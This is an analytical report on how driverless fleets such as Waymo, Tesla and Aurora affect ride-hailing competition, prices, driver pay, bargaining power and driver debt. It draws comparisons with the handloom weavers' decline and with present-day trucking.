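In *Evolution of Ride Services*, Daehoon Noh of Korea University, with Tunca and Yi Xu of Maryland, compares a platform like Uber with an integrated operator like Waymo. They find that in many larger markets the platform ends up with the larger share, higher profits, shorter waits and higher prices, even if its costs are higher. The platform can lower its commission to attract more drivers or raise it to attract fewer, while the operator has to buy cars first. Low fares reduce the platform's revenue, but they leave the operator with losses on cars it has already paid for.

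Riders don't necessarily benefit when a robotaxi firm enters the market. Tunca explains that low fares attract many more customers, who then wait longer for a car. The total supply of vehicles can even shrink. Noh and colleagues find that entry can leave society worse off, despite the extra competition, when riders are impatient and robotaxis are expensive. They expect robotaxis to overcome the platform's advantage only if the cost savings are very large.

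### Why the models disagree

For Siddiq and Taylor, a fleet makes its owner aggressive, while Noh and colleagues stress how much the owner can lose. Both can be right, over different periods. The Ojai costs $0.94 a paid mile to run, well below the $1.61 that the average Minnesota driver receives, so the fleet can undercut drivers in a price war that lasts a few months. But the company recovers the price of the car only at fares above $1.85 a mile, and it has to replace the car within about five years. At these costs, a platform that uses drivers will outlast the fleet if it can wait.

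Cheaper cars change that result. With a $30,000 robotaxi and the same running costs, the total cost is about $1.16 a paid mile, so the fleet would win both the short price war and the long one. The vehicle price probably determines which model better describes a given city.

The models also address different questions. Lian and van Ryzin explain prices, whereas Noh and colleagues compare the profits and market shares of two kinds of company. Lian and van Ryzin's model and Siddiq and Taylor's both take the number of competitors as given, so neither can predict how many will remain. All the models include human drivers as an alternative to the fleet.

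*Competition among Ride Service Providers with Autonomous Vehicles* (Ghosh and Berry, 2021) models a possible later stage in which two driverless fleets compete. If nobody would pay more than $30 for a certain trip, and running costs are ignored, the paper's demand formula implies that two fleets competing for every rider would each charge $10, while a single company would charge $15. In the paper's simulations, if a city has two busy areas with few trips between them and both fleets are small, each company may serve only one area and charge the monopoly price there, so the two don't compete on most streets. Prices fall when the fleets are larger or when more people travel between the two areas.

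### What has happened in San Francisco, Phoenix and Austin

Waymo had 22 percent of San Francisco's ride-hailing market by November 2024, the same share as Lyft, according to an investor's estimate in CleanTechnica (2025). If Uber had the other 56 percent, the sales index was about 4,100. If Waymo's riders had instead been divided between Uber and Lyft in proportion to their market shares, the index would have been about 5,950. This is close to the invented example above. By June 2025 Waymo had 27 percent and had passed Lyft, according to figures from the research firm YipitData in The Star's *Waymo leads autonomous taxi race in the US* (2025).

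A year later YipitData's estimate was much lower. *Waymo забрала до 19% рынка такси в крупных городах США* (Darth Sahara, 2026), an article on a Russian technology site, reports that in June 2026 Waymo had 15 percent of rider spending in San Francisco, 15 percent in Los Angeles and 16 percent in Phoenix, down from recent highs of 16, 17 and 19 percent. The drop from 27 to 15 percent does not show that Waymo lost riders, because the company had expanded and the estimate covered a different area. If a company provides 270,000 of 1 million rides in a small zone, and later 300,000 of 2 million in a larger one, its share falls from 27 to 15 percent while its rides increase.

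Other estimates are also hard to reconcile. Sacra puts Waymo's weekly rides at about 250,000 in San Francisco, 100,000 in Phoenix and 90,000 in Los Angeles. If Waymo's share were 15 percent in both San Francisco and Los Angeles, the Los Angeles market would be only about a third the size of San Francisco's, which is hard to believe. The two firms are probably measuring different areas.

Waymo's share is much smaller across the whole state. Hubbard found in the regulator's data that Waymo gave 1.53 million rides in California in September 2026. The blogger Donnelly cites the same regulator for 25 to 27 million Uber and Lyft trips in an average month, which gives Waymo between 5 and 6 percent of the three companies' rides. The city figure is a better measure of competition, because a rider in San Francisco can't use a car in Fresno, but the gap shows how much Waymo's share depends on the area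 counted.

Phoenix has already moved from shared to separate dispatch. Kenney (2026) reported in July, in *Uber And Waymo Broke Up In This Major US City*, that Waymo's cars are no longer available there through Uber.

Austin is the best evidence that a second driverless fleet can enter. *Musk declares Tesla Robotaxi win over Waymo* (Lambert, 2026) reports that Tesla's robotaxis drove more miles there than Waymo's in one week of October 2026. Miles are a poor measure of sales, since Waymo's cars carry no passengers for nearly half their miles in California. Nationally, Waymo still drives seven times as many miles as Tesla. If riders came to see driverless rides as a separate market, and Waymo and Tesla were the only sellers, the concentration index by miles would be about 7,800, higher than in a market split between Uber at 75 percent and Lyft at 25 percent.

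### Whose riders Waymo takes

Some Waymo rides don't replace Uber rides. YipitData's *Uber Riders Who Adopted Waymo Grew Total Rideshare Trips 11.0%* (2026) compares 268 Uber riders in the Bay Area, Los Angeles and Phoenix who first used Waymo's app in the second half of 2025 with 9,493 who never used it. Between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, Uber trips fell by 13.8 percent in the first group and 13.2 percent in the second. Adopters averaged 25.3 rides in six months across all apps, up from 22.8, while the others went from 12.9 to 11.4. By these figures, the average adopter took about 2.6 fewer Uber rides and 5.1 more with Lyft and Waymo combined. The adopters were unusually heavy Uber users and chose to try Waymo, so later customers may behave differently.

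Earnest Analytics' *Waymo is officially taking share from Uber in 2025* uses credit card data to show that Waymo customers were spending 7.5 percent less on Uber a year after their first Waymo ride. If people who never tried Waymo were also cutting back on Uber, as YipitData found for a later period, some of that decline would have happened anyway. Earnest also found that over 33 percent of Waymo customers used it again 13 quarters after their first ride, compared with 23 percent for Uber and 14 percent for Lyft, but only Waymo's earliest customers had been with the service long enough to be counted.

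Lyft may be in more danger than Uber. Khosrowshahi has said that Uber leads in San Francisco and Los Angeles with a higher share than six months earlier, according to Stocktwits' *Uber CEO Says Waymo Rollout 'Not Impacting' Business*. He has an obvious interest in saying so, but if Uber and Waymo both gained share in that period, smaller competitors, mainly Lyft, must have lost share. Robotaxis would then be replacing Lyft as the second-largest seller, and sales would be hardly less concentrated than before.

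### What riders pay

Waymo was still the most expensive of the four apps in Obi's ride requests, averaging 12.7 percent above Uber. But its prices had fallen since Obi's first survey in June 2025, while Uber and Lyft had raised theirs, according to Axios' *Tesla's robotaxis win on price, lose on wait times* (2026). Tesla charged $1.99 a kilometer, less than half what the others charged (Obi, 2026). Its fares didn't rise at busy times, and Axios thinks Tesla was probably subsidizing the rides.

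Each model matches part of the evidence. Noh and colleagues predict that the platform will have the larger share, the shorter waits and the higher fares. Uber does have more riders and shorter waits than Waymo, but Waymo charges more. Waymo's riders evidently care about something besides speed and price, and Donnelly suggests it is privacy and a cleaner car. Tesla's low fares and long waits fit the prediction much better.

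Uber's and Lyft's higher fares fit Lian and van Ryzin's worst case, which requires separate dispatch and a dominant robotaxi supplier, and San Francisco has both. The evidence is weak, however, because Obi ran its first survey in June and its second from Thanksgiving through Christmas, when demand may be higher. A proper test would compare San Francisco with Atlanta over the same months.

Only Tesla seems to be fighting a price war like the one in Siddiq and Taylor's model. Uber owns few robotaxis so far, so it has no large fleet to fill with riders.

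### Permits, exclusive contracts and merger rules

Regulators influence how many companies can enter the market by deciding who may run driverless vehicles and where. In August 2026 California allowed Waymo to expand across the Bay Area and Los Angeles and into Sacramento and San Diego. Hubbard reports that the area in Waymo's filings grew from 1,796 census tracts in five counties to 6,298 in 18, although the company said it would open the new areas gradually. Each competitor needs its own approval, so a slow process protects whichever company is approved first.

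Waymo and Uber are lobbying for different rules. Waymo spent more than $1 million lobbying the US government between April and June 2026, over twice as much as a year earlier, according to Ars Technica's *Waymo doubles spending on lobbying in robotaxi battle with Uber* (2026). Waymo wants a faster route to fully driverless service, which suits it because it has cars ready to expand. Uber favors a staggered rollout, which would give most of its partners the time they need to catch up.

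Exclusive contracts are a private barrier of the same kind. While Uber is the only app with Waymo's cars in Austin and Atlanta, a smaller app like Lyft can't offer them there at any price. Waymo's co-chief executive, Tekedra Mawakana, complained instead about riders' experience on Uber, calling it a "crapshoot," according to Slashdot's *Waymo Cuts Ties With Uber, Will Serve Riders Directly* (2026). When Waymo's own app opens in those cities in 2028, riders will have another company to buy rides from. The two networks will also be less dense unless Uber keeps a large share of Waymo's cars.

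Merger law is not designed for fleets that grow by buying new cars. Competition authorities use the concentration index mainly to judge whether one firm may buy another. If Waymo bought Lyft, they could compare the index before and after the deal. If Waymo instead grows from 4,000 cars to 20,000 by ordering new ones, there is no merger to review, however far the ownership index rises.

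## What happens to the drivers who remain, and to the cars they own?

Estimates of Waymo's share of ride-hailing in San Francisco range from 15 to 27 percent, depending on the date and the area counted, so human drivers still do most of the work even where robotaxis are well established. How much those drivers earn depends largely on how well a platform can operate without them.

### Bargaining when the platform has another car

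The rider pays $18.66 for the Minnesota trip. If the driver won't accept less than $9 and no other car is nearby, the driver and the platform have $9.66 to divide, and an even split gives the driver $13.83.

Suppose the platform has a robotaxi nearby. It has already paid for the car, so the eight-mile trip costs it only about $7.52, at the Ojai's 94 cents a mile. The platform keeps $11.14, more than it could make from the cheapest driver, so the driver gets no trip. If the robotaxi is far enough away that half of riders would cancel, the platform can expect only $5.57 without the driver. Using the driver then adds $4.09, and splitting that gain evenly brings the driver's pay to about $11.

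Platforms set pay for all drivers, rather than haggling over each trip, and see how many log on. A platform with robotaxis can let more drivers leave. According to Axios' *Atlanta rideshare drivers push back against robotaxis* (2026), Uber CEO Dara Khosrowshahi said in June that the company was recruiting fewer human drivers in Atlanta and Austin, partly to protect the earnings of those already there. Many drivers quit within a year, so their number can fall quickly without Uber dismissing anyone. Khosrowshahi has also said that drivers in those two cities are making more money, which could be true even if Uber's total pay to drivers there is falling.

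### Who gets the good trips

A platform with its own cars also decides which requests its drivers see. *The Impact of Autonomous Vehicles on Ride-Hailing Platforms with Strategic Human Drivers* (Gao, Wu and colleagues, 2024) models a city with several regions, where the platform directs its own cars and drivers go wherever they expect to earn the most. The platform keeps the whole fare on its own cars' trips but only a commission on a driver's. Gao and colleagues prove that, when the platform maximizes its profit, drivers get work only if all of its own cars are fully busy.

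Drivers would often rather queue in a busy region than drive empty to a quiet one. The platform can send its own cars into the busy region, which lengthens the queue and pushes drivers outward, or it can leave drivers the convenient trips and send its cars to places drivers avoid. Drivers who own their cars can decide where to wait, but the platform controls what they know when they decide. It may even hide some downtown requests that none of its own cars will serve, because drivers who see less work there will move.

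The platform could follow a simpler policy of serving riders with its own cars first, without considering how drivers will react. Gao and colleagues prove that this policy costs the platform at most 20 percent of the best possible profit in a city with two regions, and they suspect the same limit holds for cities with more regions.

Drivers can also gain from a platform's fleet. *The Impact of Automation on Workers When Workers Are Strategic* (Benjaafar, Wang and Yang, 2025) separates two effects. Robotaxis give the platform a substitute for drivers, which lowers pay (the displacement effect). But by placing its own cars well, the platform can also induce drivers to wait where they are more productive (the incentive effect). In some settings the incentive effect is stronger, and the platform hires more drivers at higher effective wages. The outcome depends on the cost of a robotaxi and on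 whether the platform offers trips to drivers or to its own cars first. Presumably drivers do best when robotaxis are too expensive for the platform to buy many, an advantage that would shrink as the cars get cheaper.

### New York with fewer drivers, then none

Francisco Castro of UCLA, Jian Gao of Amazon and Sébastien Martin of Northwestern simulated what happens when drivers can leave. Their working paper, described in UCLA Anderson Review's *Uber's Conundrum*, uses 1.1 million New York trips taken in the late morning and early afternoon on workdays in January 2020. The simulator sends the nearest car to each request and predicts how drivers respond as the platform adds robotaxis.

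With 13,000 human-driven cars and no robotaxis, 93 percent of people who requested a ride got one. As robotaxis arrive, the platform gives them priority, drivers earn less, and some quit faster than the platform can replace them. When service falls below a set threshold, the platform favors its drivers to keep them from leaving. It stops once its robotaxi fleet is large enough, and eventually it uses only robotaxis. With 9,000 robotaxis and no drivers, 84 percent of people who requested a ride got one, so the share left without a ride rose from 7 to 16 percent.

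In the simulation, service fell by about 5 percent in Times Square and by 13 percent in Stapleton, a neighborhood on Staten Island, because the platform put its robotaxis where they earned the most. The average wait rose by about a minute in Times Square and by 20 minutes in some outlying areas. Simulated riders gave up after 20 minutes, so people in those areas could hardly get a car.

In the simulation, the company with no drivers ends up with a fleet 31 percent smaller than the original, probably because it has to pay for each extra car itself. Because the fleets differ in size, the simulation does not show that a robotaxi serves riders worse than a driver. The trips also come from the middle of the day, and a fleet sized for those hours would leave far more people waiting on a Saturday night. New York can't yet test any of this, since Waymo's permit to test its cars there with a safety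 driver expired in March 2026, according to Open Plans' *How Would For-Hire Autonomous Vehicles Impact NYC?*.

During the transition, drivers should have the most power at busy times and in neighborhoods that robotaxis serve poorly. A driver on Staten Island may face little competition but still have too few passengers to make a living. Peak hours are more valuable, but a $30,000 robotaxi would be cheap enough for a company to buy mainly for the weekend rush.

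Rules also protect some work. In October 2025, robotaxis could not yet serve the Los Angeles airport, and drivers gathered there to wait for passengers (KQED, 2025). Waymo had over 600 cars spread over more than 120 square miles of the city, or about five per square mile. Drivers also do more than drive. Leah Kaplan, a doctoral student who worked on a George Washington University study of Waymo, told the Nashville Scene that it is easy to forget the other things a driver provides (GW Engineering, *How Waymo's Autonomous Taxis May Reshape Rideshare Employment*, 2025). Some passengers need help with a wheelchair or heavy bags, which is one reason to keep some drivers.

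### What drivers earn in robotaxi cities

Most of the evidence on pay comes from Gridwise, which makes an app that drivers use to track their earnings and mileage. The company pools records from drivers who link their accounts, and its report on robotaxis draws on a database of over 800 million trips (Gridwise Analytics, 2026). Drivers who track their earnings probably drive more than average, so the results may fit part-timers less well.

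Gridwise's *How Are Robotaxis Affecting Driver Pay in AV Cities?* (2025) compares the median driver in July 2024 and July 2025. The last column, from Gridwise's *Robotaxis are active in more cities than ever*, shows the change in the platform fee rate from the second quarter of 2024 to the second quarter of 2026. This rate resembles the take rate but appears to leave out insurance costs.

| Area | Trips per hour | Pay per hour | Pay per month | Platform fee rate, over two years |
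|---|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | −9.9% | −4.7% | −18.4% | −3.3% |
| San Francisco | −5.1% | −6.9% | +7.8% | −46.3% |
| Phoenix | +0.9% | −3.8% | −9.0% | −12.9% |
| Austin | +1.3% | −5.3% | −7.0% | −18.4% |
| National figure | −2.7% | +1.0% | +8.0% | +6.9% |

(The national fee rate excludes the robotaxi cities.) Hourly pay fell in all four cities while it rose nationally. Waymo opened to the public in Los Angeles in November 2024, between the two dates. Monthly pay there fell far more than hourly pay, which implies that the median driver worked about 14 percent fewer hours. The same calculation implies about 16 percent more hours in San Francisco, where drivers seem to have made up for lower hourly pay by working longer. Later data also show Los Angeles drivers working less and earning less overall since Waymo arrived, according to a Gridwise analysis reported in October in *Waymo may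 be reshaping the economics for LA Uber and Lyft drivers* (Tidmarsh, 2026).

Waymo probably didn't cause all of that decline. The drops in hours and in trips per hour imply that the median Los Angeles driver gave roughly 23 percent fewer rides in a month, though medians don't multiply exactly. Even a year later, Waymo had only about 15 percent of rider spending in Los Angeles, and some of its rides didn't replace rides with drivers. The rest of the decline may have come from more drivers competing for the same trips or fewer people going out. The city had major wildfires in January 2025, and immigration raids and a downtown curfew that June.

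Demand may have been weak for reasons unrelated to robotaxis. In YipitData's panel, riders who never tried Waymo cut their Uber trips almost as much as those who did. Gig pay fell in 12 of 15 large metropolitan areas in 2025, according to figures from Solo, an app for gig workers, reported in the trade newsletter The Rideshare Guy. Gridwise also names tourism, weather, local events and changes to the apps as possible causes.

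Some drivers report losses much larger than the 7 percent fall in Gridwise's median. The Rideshare Guy's *New Data Shows AVs Are Cutting Into Rideshare Driver Pay* cites drivers in Austin who reported declines of 30 to 40 percent. Both figures can be accurate, since a median doesn't show the largest losses and the drivers who lost most are likely to speak up. The Atlanta Rideshare Drivers Union also reports lower pay and longer waits since Waymo arrived in June 2025, but it relies on screenshots that members share in a chat group. Liza Ramsey, a union spokesperson, acknowledged that higher gas and insurance costs could also play a role, according to Axios.

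### Why did platforms cut their own share?

By 2026 the platforms were keeping less of each fare in cities with robotaxis. In San Francisco the median platform fee fell from $3.10 to $1.64 a trip over two years, while the median rider still paid $16.95. Across the five cities Gridwise studied, average bonus pay rose from $0.50 to $1.43 a trip. Incentive pay, which Gridwise counts separately, fell from $0.41 to $0.18, so the two together rose by $0.70.

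A platform without its own robotaxis has good reason not to raise fares or cut drivers' pay when a rival has them. If Uber raises fares in San Francisco, riders can switch to Waymo, and if it cuts drivers' pay, it loses the only cars it has. Drivers can therefore gain from a robotaxi company that competes with their platform, at least while the platform depends on them. They have less to gain from robotaxis on their own platform, which compete with them for trips.

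The cities don't divide neatly that way, however. Waymo has its own app in both Los Angeles and San Francisco, but the fee rate barely changed in Los Angeles. In Atlanta, where riders book Waymo's cars through Uber, the rate fell by 28.7 percent. Gridwise cautions that it can't separate the effect of robotaxis from other factors in these markets.

The lower fees also did not clearly leave drivers better off. San Francisco drivers earned 16 percent more per quarter in 2026 than two years earlier. But the median driver's monthly earnings nationally rose 8 percent in the year to July 2025, and Gridwise's *Premium rides are boosting Uber and Lyft* puts national pay at $24.41 per working hour in the second quarter of 2026, up 7.3 percent in a year. San Francisco's gain therefore looks about average. It also covers only drivers who kept working, so the median would rise if the lowest earners quit,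 even if no one's pay increased.

### Fewer companies that need drivers

Waymo competes with Uber and Lyft for riders but not for drivers. In a city where Uber sells 75 percent of the rides and Lyft sells 25 percent, the concentration index is 6,250 for both ride sales and driver hiring. If a robotaxi company takes all of Lyft's riders and Lyft closes, the sales index stays the same, but the hiring index rises to 10,000 because Uber is the only company left that needs drivers.

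Drivers who work for both Uber and Lyft can turn down a bad offer from one app and take a trip from the other, even though their cars and skills are the same as other drivers'. They would lose that option if Lyft left the city.

Automation creates some jobs outside ride-hailing, though far fewer than it replaces. Companies will need about 190 workers to build and service every 1,000 robotaxis they put on the road each year, according to Fortune (2026). A thousand cars with Waymo's workload replace roughly 750 to 1,400 full-time drivers, so the new jobs equal 14 to 25 percent of the old ones. Many of the new jobs are in factories, which may be in another state and need new workers only while fleets keep growing. Anthony Tan, chief executive of the Singapore company Grab, has suggested that drivers could label data, replace sensors or supervise vehicles remotely.

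### Strikes and the right to bargain

Drivers who strike take their cars with them, whereas striking factory workers leave behind machines that the employer can try to run with other people. A platform that owns no vehicles could therefore have to shut down for the day if most of its drivers strike.

Such a strike is hard to organize because drivers work alone, most of them part-time, and still owe their car payments during a strike. Fares also rise when cars are scarce, so the drivers who keep working earn more than usual. Robotaxis weaken the threat further, because riders can take a Waymo during the strike and may keep using it afterward. A platform with its own fleet could keep serving part of the city.

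Drivers' ownership of their equipment also makes it legally harder for them to bargain together. The platforms treat them as independent businesses, which US antitrust law generally forbids to agree on prices. A state can make an exception if it supervises the bargaining. Massachusetts voters approved such a law in November 2024. California followed with Assembly Bill 1340, which took effect in January 2026 and for the first time allows ride-hailing drivers there to form unions and bargain collectively with Uber and Lyft, according to Richmond Confidential (2025). Drivers it interviewed were cautiously optimistic, but many doubted that the law would reverse the fall in their earnings. *California rideshare drivers join counterparts in unionization push* (Buhl, 2026) reports that low pay, expensive gas and a lack of transparency about pay have motivated the organizing since then.

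A union can bargain over pay with Uber and Lyft but not with Waymo, whose trips have no drivers. The cost of a robotaxi therefore limits how much pay the union can win. Minnesota drivers receive $1.61 per paid mile, and Waymo's Ojai robotaxi costs $1.64 to $1.85. A 10 percent raise would bring drivers' pay to $1.77, more than the Ojai costs in a good quarter.

A $30,000 robotaxi would cost about $1.16 a paid mile, or $9.28 for the Minnesota trip. A driver who matched that price would have $2.28 left after paying the whole cost of the car, or about $5.40 an hour. A driver who would own the car anyway, and counts only the extra costs of driving, as HR&A Advisors does, would make about $13.40 an hour. If robotaxis became that cheap, the drivers who remained would mostly be people with a household car and a few spare hours, who would also be the hardest to organize.

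Platforms can also deactivate a driver's account, leaving the driver with a car and car payments but no trips. A New York City law now lets drivers appeal deactivations to a city agency instead of relying on the company's own process, The Rideshare Guy reports. The Independent Drivers Guild, a drivers' organization, says late changes weakened the law, and Lyft says it will harm riders' safety.

### Asking the city instead

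Drivers in Atlanta have turned to politics because they can't bargain with Waymo. They rallied in July 2026 and circulated a petition to regulate its cars, according to 95.5 WSB's *Rideshare drivers rally against Waymo expansion in metro Atlanta* (2026). In August the union asked the city council for a fee of 50 cents to $1 on each robotaxi ride, to pay for training and grants for displaced drivers. It also wants limits on the number of robotaxis and a ban on airport pickups. Georgia law broadly permits driverless vehicles, so some of these measures would need the state's approval.

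The fee would not raise much yet. If Waymo's 200 or so cars in Atlanta each gave 19 rides a day, the company's average in February, they would give about 1.4 million rides a year, and the fee would raise between $700,000 and $1.4 million. Waymo has offered many times that amount, $20 million, in a support fund for displaced drivers. But if the fund were divided among as many drivers as Uber has in Chicago, each would get a single payment of about $360. Banning robotaxis from airport pickups might be worth more to drivers, because it would reserve some of their most reliable trips for them.

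Uber has said it wants a managed system with both drivers and robotaxis, along with help for workers who lose their jobs. Yildirim reports that Khosrowshahi argues robotaxis should spread more slowly and deliberately than other AI has, to avoid a public backlash.

### The car, the loan and the medallion

A driver who stops driving can sell the car or keep it for private use, but must still repay any loan on it. Suppose a driver borrowed $26,000 over six years at 12 percent and pays $508 a month. (These terms are invented, though the price is close to the Minnesota average.) After two years the driver still owes about $19,300. If heavy use has reduced the car's resale value to $14,000, selling it leaves a debt of $5,300. Keeping it means paying $508 a month without the income that was supposed to cover it.

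The loss falls mostly on people who bought a car to drive for a platform. Buchak found these drivers mainly in poorer areas. Drivers who already had a car lose little on it, and those who rent can return the car. Drivers can also cancel their extra insurance. Those who bought more expensive cars for premium services could lose more, and Gridwise found that premium rides grew from 14 to 20 percent of Uber trips between 2024 and 2026.

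Even if many drivers sold their cars at once, they would hardly affect used-car prices. Uber had about 800,000 American drivers at the end of 2016, while Americans buy well over 30 million used cars a year. The cars are also useful to people who have never driven for Uber, which limits how far their prices can fall.

Unlike a car, a New York taxi medallion has only one use. It is a city permit that lets a yellow taxi pick up passengers who hail it on the street. The city has issued only about 13,600, and their price depended on keeping other cars out of the trade. In 2014 medallions sold for more than $1 million, and many owner-drivers had borrowed heavily to buy one or against one they already owned. Then Uber and Lyft brought in thousands of cars that needed no medallion. By 2018 some medallions sold for less than $200,000.

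The drivers' union put its members' average medallion debt at about $550,000. An owner with that much debt who sold at $200,000 would still have owed $350,000, about 66 times the shortfall on the car in the example. Quartz compares drivers' car loans today with the medallion collapse. In both cases, drivers borrowed to work in a trade that new technology then disrupted, but a car loan is much smaller and the car keeps some value.

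New York eventually took on part of the medallion losses. In November 2021 the city, the union and Marblegate, the largest holder of the loans, agreed to reduce each eligible loan to $200,000, with Marblegate forgiving the rest. The city would pay $30,000 of the $200,000 and guarantee the remaining $170,000, and owners would pay no more than $1,122 a month.

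## Has the same shift happened, or begun, in other trades?

The robotaxi business is too young to show how the replacement of workers and their equipment ends. British handloom weaving went through the whole process in about fifty years. Trucking, delivery and freelance work are at much earlier stages.

| Trade | What the worker supplied | Replacement | Who owns the replacement | Number of firms |
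|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cotton weaving, 1800s | A handloom, owned or rented | Power looms in factories | Mill owners | Hundreds of mills in place of some 240,000 weavers |
| Long-distance trucking | A truck | A driverless truck | Mostly the developer so far, with large carriers to follow | Very many carriers, very few developers |
| Local delivery | A car or bicycle | Sidewalk robots and drones | Robot companies and delivery apps | Few apps, before and after |
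| Freelance writing and coding | A computer and a skill | AI models in data centers | AI developers and the companies they rent from | Many freelancers, few leading developers |

### The handloom weavers

Cotton weaving grew quickly in the late 1700s because machines had made yarn cheap. Spinning 100 pounds of cotton took over 50,000 hours in the early 1700s and about 300 by 1795. More yarn meant more work for weavers, and a handloom was cheap and fitted in a cottage, so thousands of people took up the trade, including many former spinners. *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson* (Acemoglu and Johnson, 2024) compares some of these weavers, who sold cloth rather than labor, to independent businesspeople. Others rented their looms from merchants, who also supplied the materials.

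Workers at the time noticed that ownership depended on the kind of machine. In 1780 cotton spinners told a parliamentary committee that jennies, spinning machines small enough for a house, were "in the Hands of the Poor," while the rich generally had the factory machines.

Power looms brought the same shift to weaving that the factory machines had brought to spinning. Britain had 2,400 power looms in 1813, 14,150 in 1820 and at least 100,000 by 1833. The employment figures below come from a series that the statistician George Henry Wood published in 1910.

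| Year | Handloom weavers | Cotton factory workers (spinning and weaving) |
|---|---|---|
| 1788 | 108,000 | 60,000 |
| 1806 | 184,000 | 90,000 |
| 1820 | 240,000 | 126,000 |
| 1831 | 240,000 | 187,000 |
| 1839 | 135,000 | 259,000 |
| 1850 | 40,000 | 331,000 |
| 1862 | 3,000 | 452,000 |

Handloom weavers' pay collapsed long before their numbers did. They earned about 20 shillings a week in 1806, 8¼ in 1820 and 6¼ in 1830. Factory workers earned about 10 shillings in both 1806 and 1820, so weavers went from earning twice as much as them to nearly a fifth less. Using a price index by the economic historian Robert Allen, Acemoglu and Johnson find that weavers' real pay more than halved between 1806 and 1820.

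That decline began before power looms could have caused it. Piece rates, the pay for each length of cloth, were already falling soon after 1800. In the century's first decade a power loom was hardly faster than a handloom, and in 1813 there was only about one power loom for every 90 handloom weavers. A more likely cause is that the number of weavers had nearly doubled in 25 years, because the trade was so easy to enter. Power looms mattered more by the mid-1820s, when one was up to seven and a half times as fast as a handloom and a boy minding two could produce up to fifteen times as much as a weaver at home.

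Allen's *The hand-loom weaver and the power loom* (2018) argues that weavers' high earnings gave inventors a reason to develop the power loom, which later drove those earnings down. High pay for drivers gives robotaxi companies a similar incentive.

Owning a loom made the fall in pay worse. Wood's figures for a family of six near Colne, in Lancashire, separate what the family earned from what it spent on loom repairs, rent and similar costs:

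| Shillings per week | 1814 | 1820 | 1833 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Family earnings | 52 | 23⅓ | 12 |
| Loom repairs, rent and similar costs | 5¼ | 5¼ | 4¼ |
| Left for food, clothing and everything else | 46¾ | 18 | 7¾ |

These costs hardly changed as pay fell, so they grew from a tenth of the family's earnings to more than a third. Earnings fell by 77 percent, and what was left after these costs fell by 83 percent. A ride-hailing driver is more exposed to this effect, because car costs already use up more than half of the Minnesota driver's pay.

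There were as many handloom weavers in 1831 as in 1820, and 40,000 were still working in 1850, 37 years after power looms began to spread. Growing demand for cloth helped keep them in work, as annual imports of raw cotton rose from 26 million pounds in the early 1790s to 300 million in the early 1830s. Some weavers also preferred poverty at home to factory discipline. But many had no alternative, since factories hired few weavers before the 1820s and mostly wanted women and children, whom they could pay less. In America, the power loom had almost completely replaced the handloom by 1860, according to *The Draper Loom in New England Textiles, 1894–1914*.

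### Who owned the mills

The looms passed from a very large group of owners to a small one, but no company came close to controlling the sale of cloth. Lyons (1985), in *Vertical Integration in the British Cotton Industry, 1825–1850*, reports bankruptcies as a percentage of firms in and around Lancashire, the industry's core region. His percentages imply that in the mid-1820s about 475 firms only spun cotton and about 320 both spun and wove it.

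If 240,000 weavers each owned one loom and 320 firms of equal size replaced them all, the concentration index for loom ownership would rise about 750-fold, from 0.04 to about 31. Merger authorities today would still call that market extremely competitive. Real firms differed in size, so the actual index would have been higher, though hardly high enough to concern regulators.

Mills that combined spinning with weaving didn't displace the specialists either. Lyons found no trend in that direction between 1825 and 1850, though historians had usually assumed one, and only one in fifteen of the spinning firms he traced from 1825 had added weaving by 1835.

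A weaving business still needed a minimum size. Later in the century, the average weaving shed in North Lancashire had 600 power looms and the largest firm had 4,500, according to Schulze-Gaevernitz's *The Cotton Trade in England and on the Continent*. The smallest sheds had 110 to 130, because an employer with fewer looms would still have had to pay an overlooker. A family could afford one loom, but not a hundred looms, a building and an engine. But some people outside the trade owned part of a mill. Preston History's *Social and Political Leadership in Preston 1820-60* mentions a grocer and a barrister among the kinds of people who invested as partners.

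Competition among hundreds of mills did little for workers' bargaining power. Acemoglu and Johnson cite contemporary reports that factory owners in the same area agreed not to hire workers who had quit one another's mills. A weaver with a loom at home could sell to a different merchant, but a factory worker in such an area effectively had one employer.

### American truckers today

Trucking in the United States is still mostly made up of small owners. Nearly half of all fleets have a single truck and 90 percent have ten or fewer, according to the *2022 Owner Operator Survey* by OOIDA, an association of owner-operators. Phenomenal World (2026) estimates that leading carriers such as Knight-Swift and J.B. Hunt take only about 4 percent of revenue in full-truckload freight, where one customer's goods fill the trailer. If the five carriers it lists are the largest, the concentration index for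 that market must be below 60.

The number of owner-operators is surprisingly uncertain. Bureau of Transportation Statistics' *Counting the Transportation Workforce* (2024) reports two official figures:

| Source | Date | Owner-operators | Share of truck drivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey-based estimate of self-employed truck drivers | 2022 | 293,900 | 7.5% |
| Registered carriers with one truck and one driver | November 2023 | 922,854 | 11.1% |

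The first figure includes delivery van drivers, and only 164,600 of the people it counts drove heavy tractor-trailers. The second probably includes many people who do little trucking, since its percentage implies 8.3 million truck drivers, more than twice as many as the first. It should also miss most of the owner-operators who work under a bigger carrier's registration. In a 2024 survey of OOIDA's members, 46 percent leased their trucks to a carrier and 44 percent had their own authority, a federal permit to haul freight for hire, according to Truck Drivers US's *OOIDA research highlights challenges and realities for owner operators* (2025). For long-distance trucking, the 164,600 is probably the more useful number.

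### Who holds the driverless trucks

Aurora, which bought Uber's self-driving unit in 2020, is the leading developer of driverless trucks. Thoelcke (2026), in *5 Strategic Buyers That Could Transform Aurora Innovation Into an Industry Powerhouse*, calls it the only company running driverless heavy trucks at scale on American public roads. Its trucks had driven 440,000 miles without a driver by June 2026, according to Paxton (2026), in *The State of Autonomous Trucks in 2026*.

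*Aurora二季巨亏2.7亿 自动驾驶卡车每英里定价曝光* (2026), an article on the Chinese financial site CFi.CN, compares Aurora's two ways of selling its self-driving truck service. In the first, Aurora acts as the carrier. It holds the operating permit, controls and insures the truck, and aims to charge more than $2 a mile. In the second, which Aurora calls "driver as a service," a carrier buys and runs the truck and pays Aurora a subscription of at least $0.85 a mile for the driving. Aurora plans to start moving customers to the subscription in 2027.

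In late 2026, the developer owns most of the driverless trucks. Aurora bought the International tractors for its own transport service, according to Transport Topics' *Aurora Prepares for Pivotal Launches as Losses Continue in Q3* (2025), and it planned to have more than 200 driverless trucks by the end of 2026. The main exception is in the oil fields of West Texas, where the sand company Atlas Energy Solutions owns the driverless trucks that Kodiak, a rival developer, began supplying in 2025.

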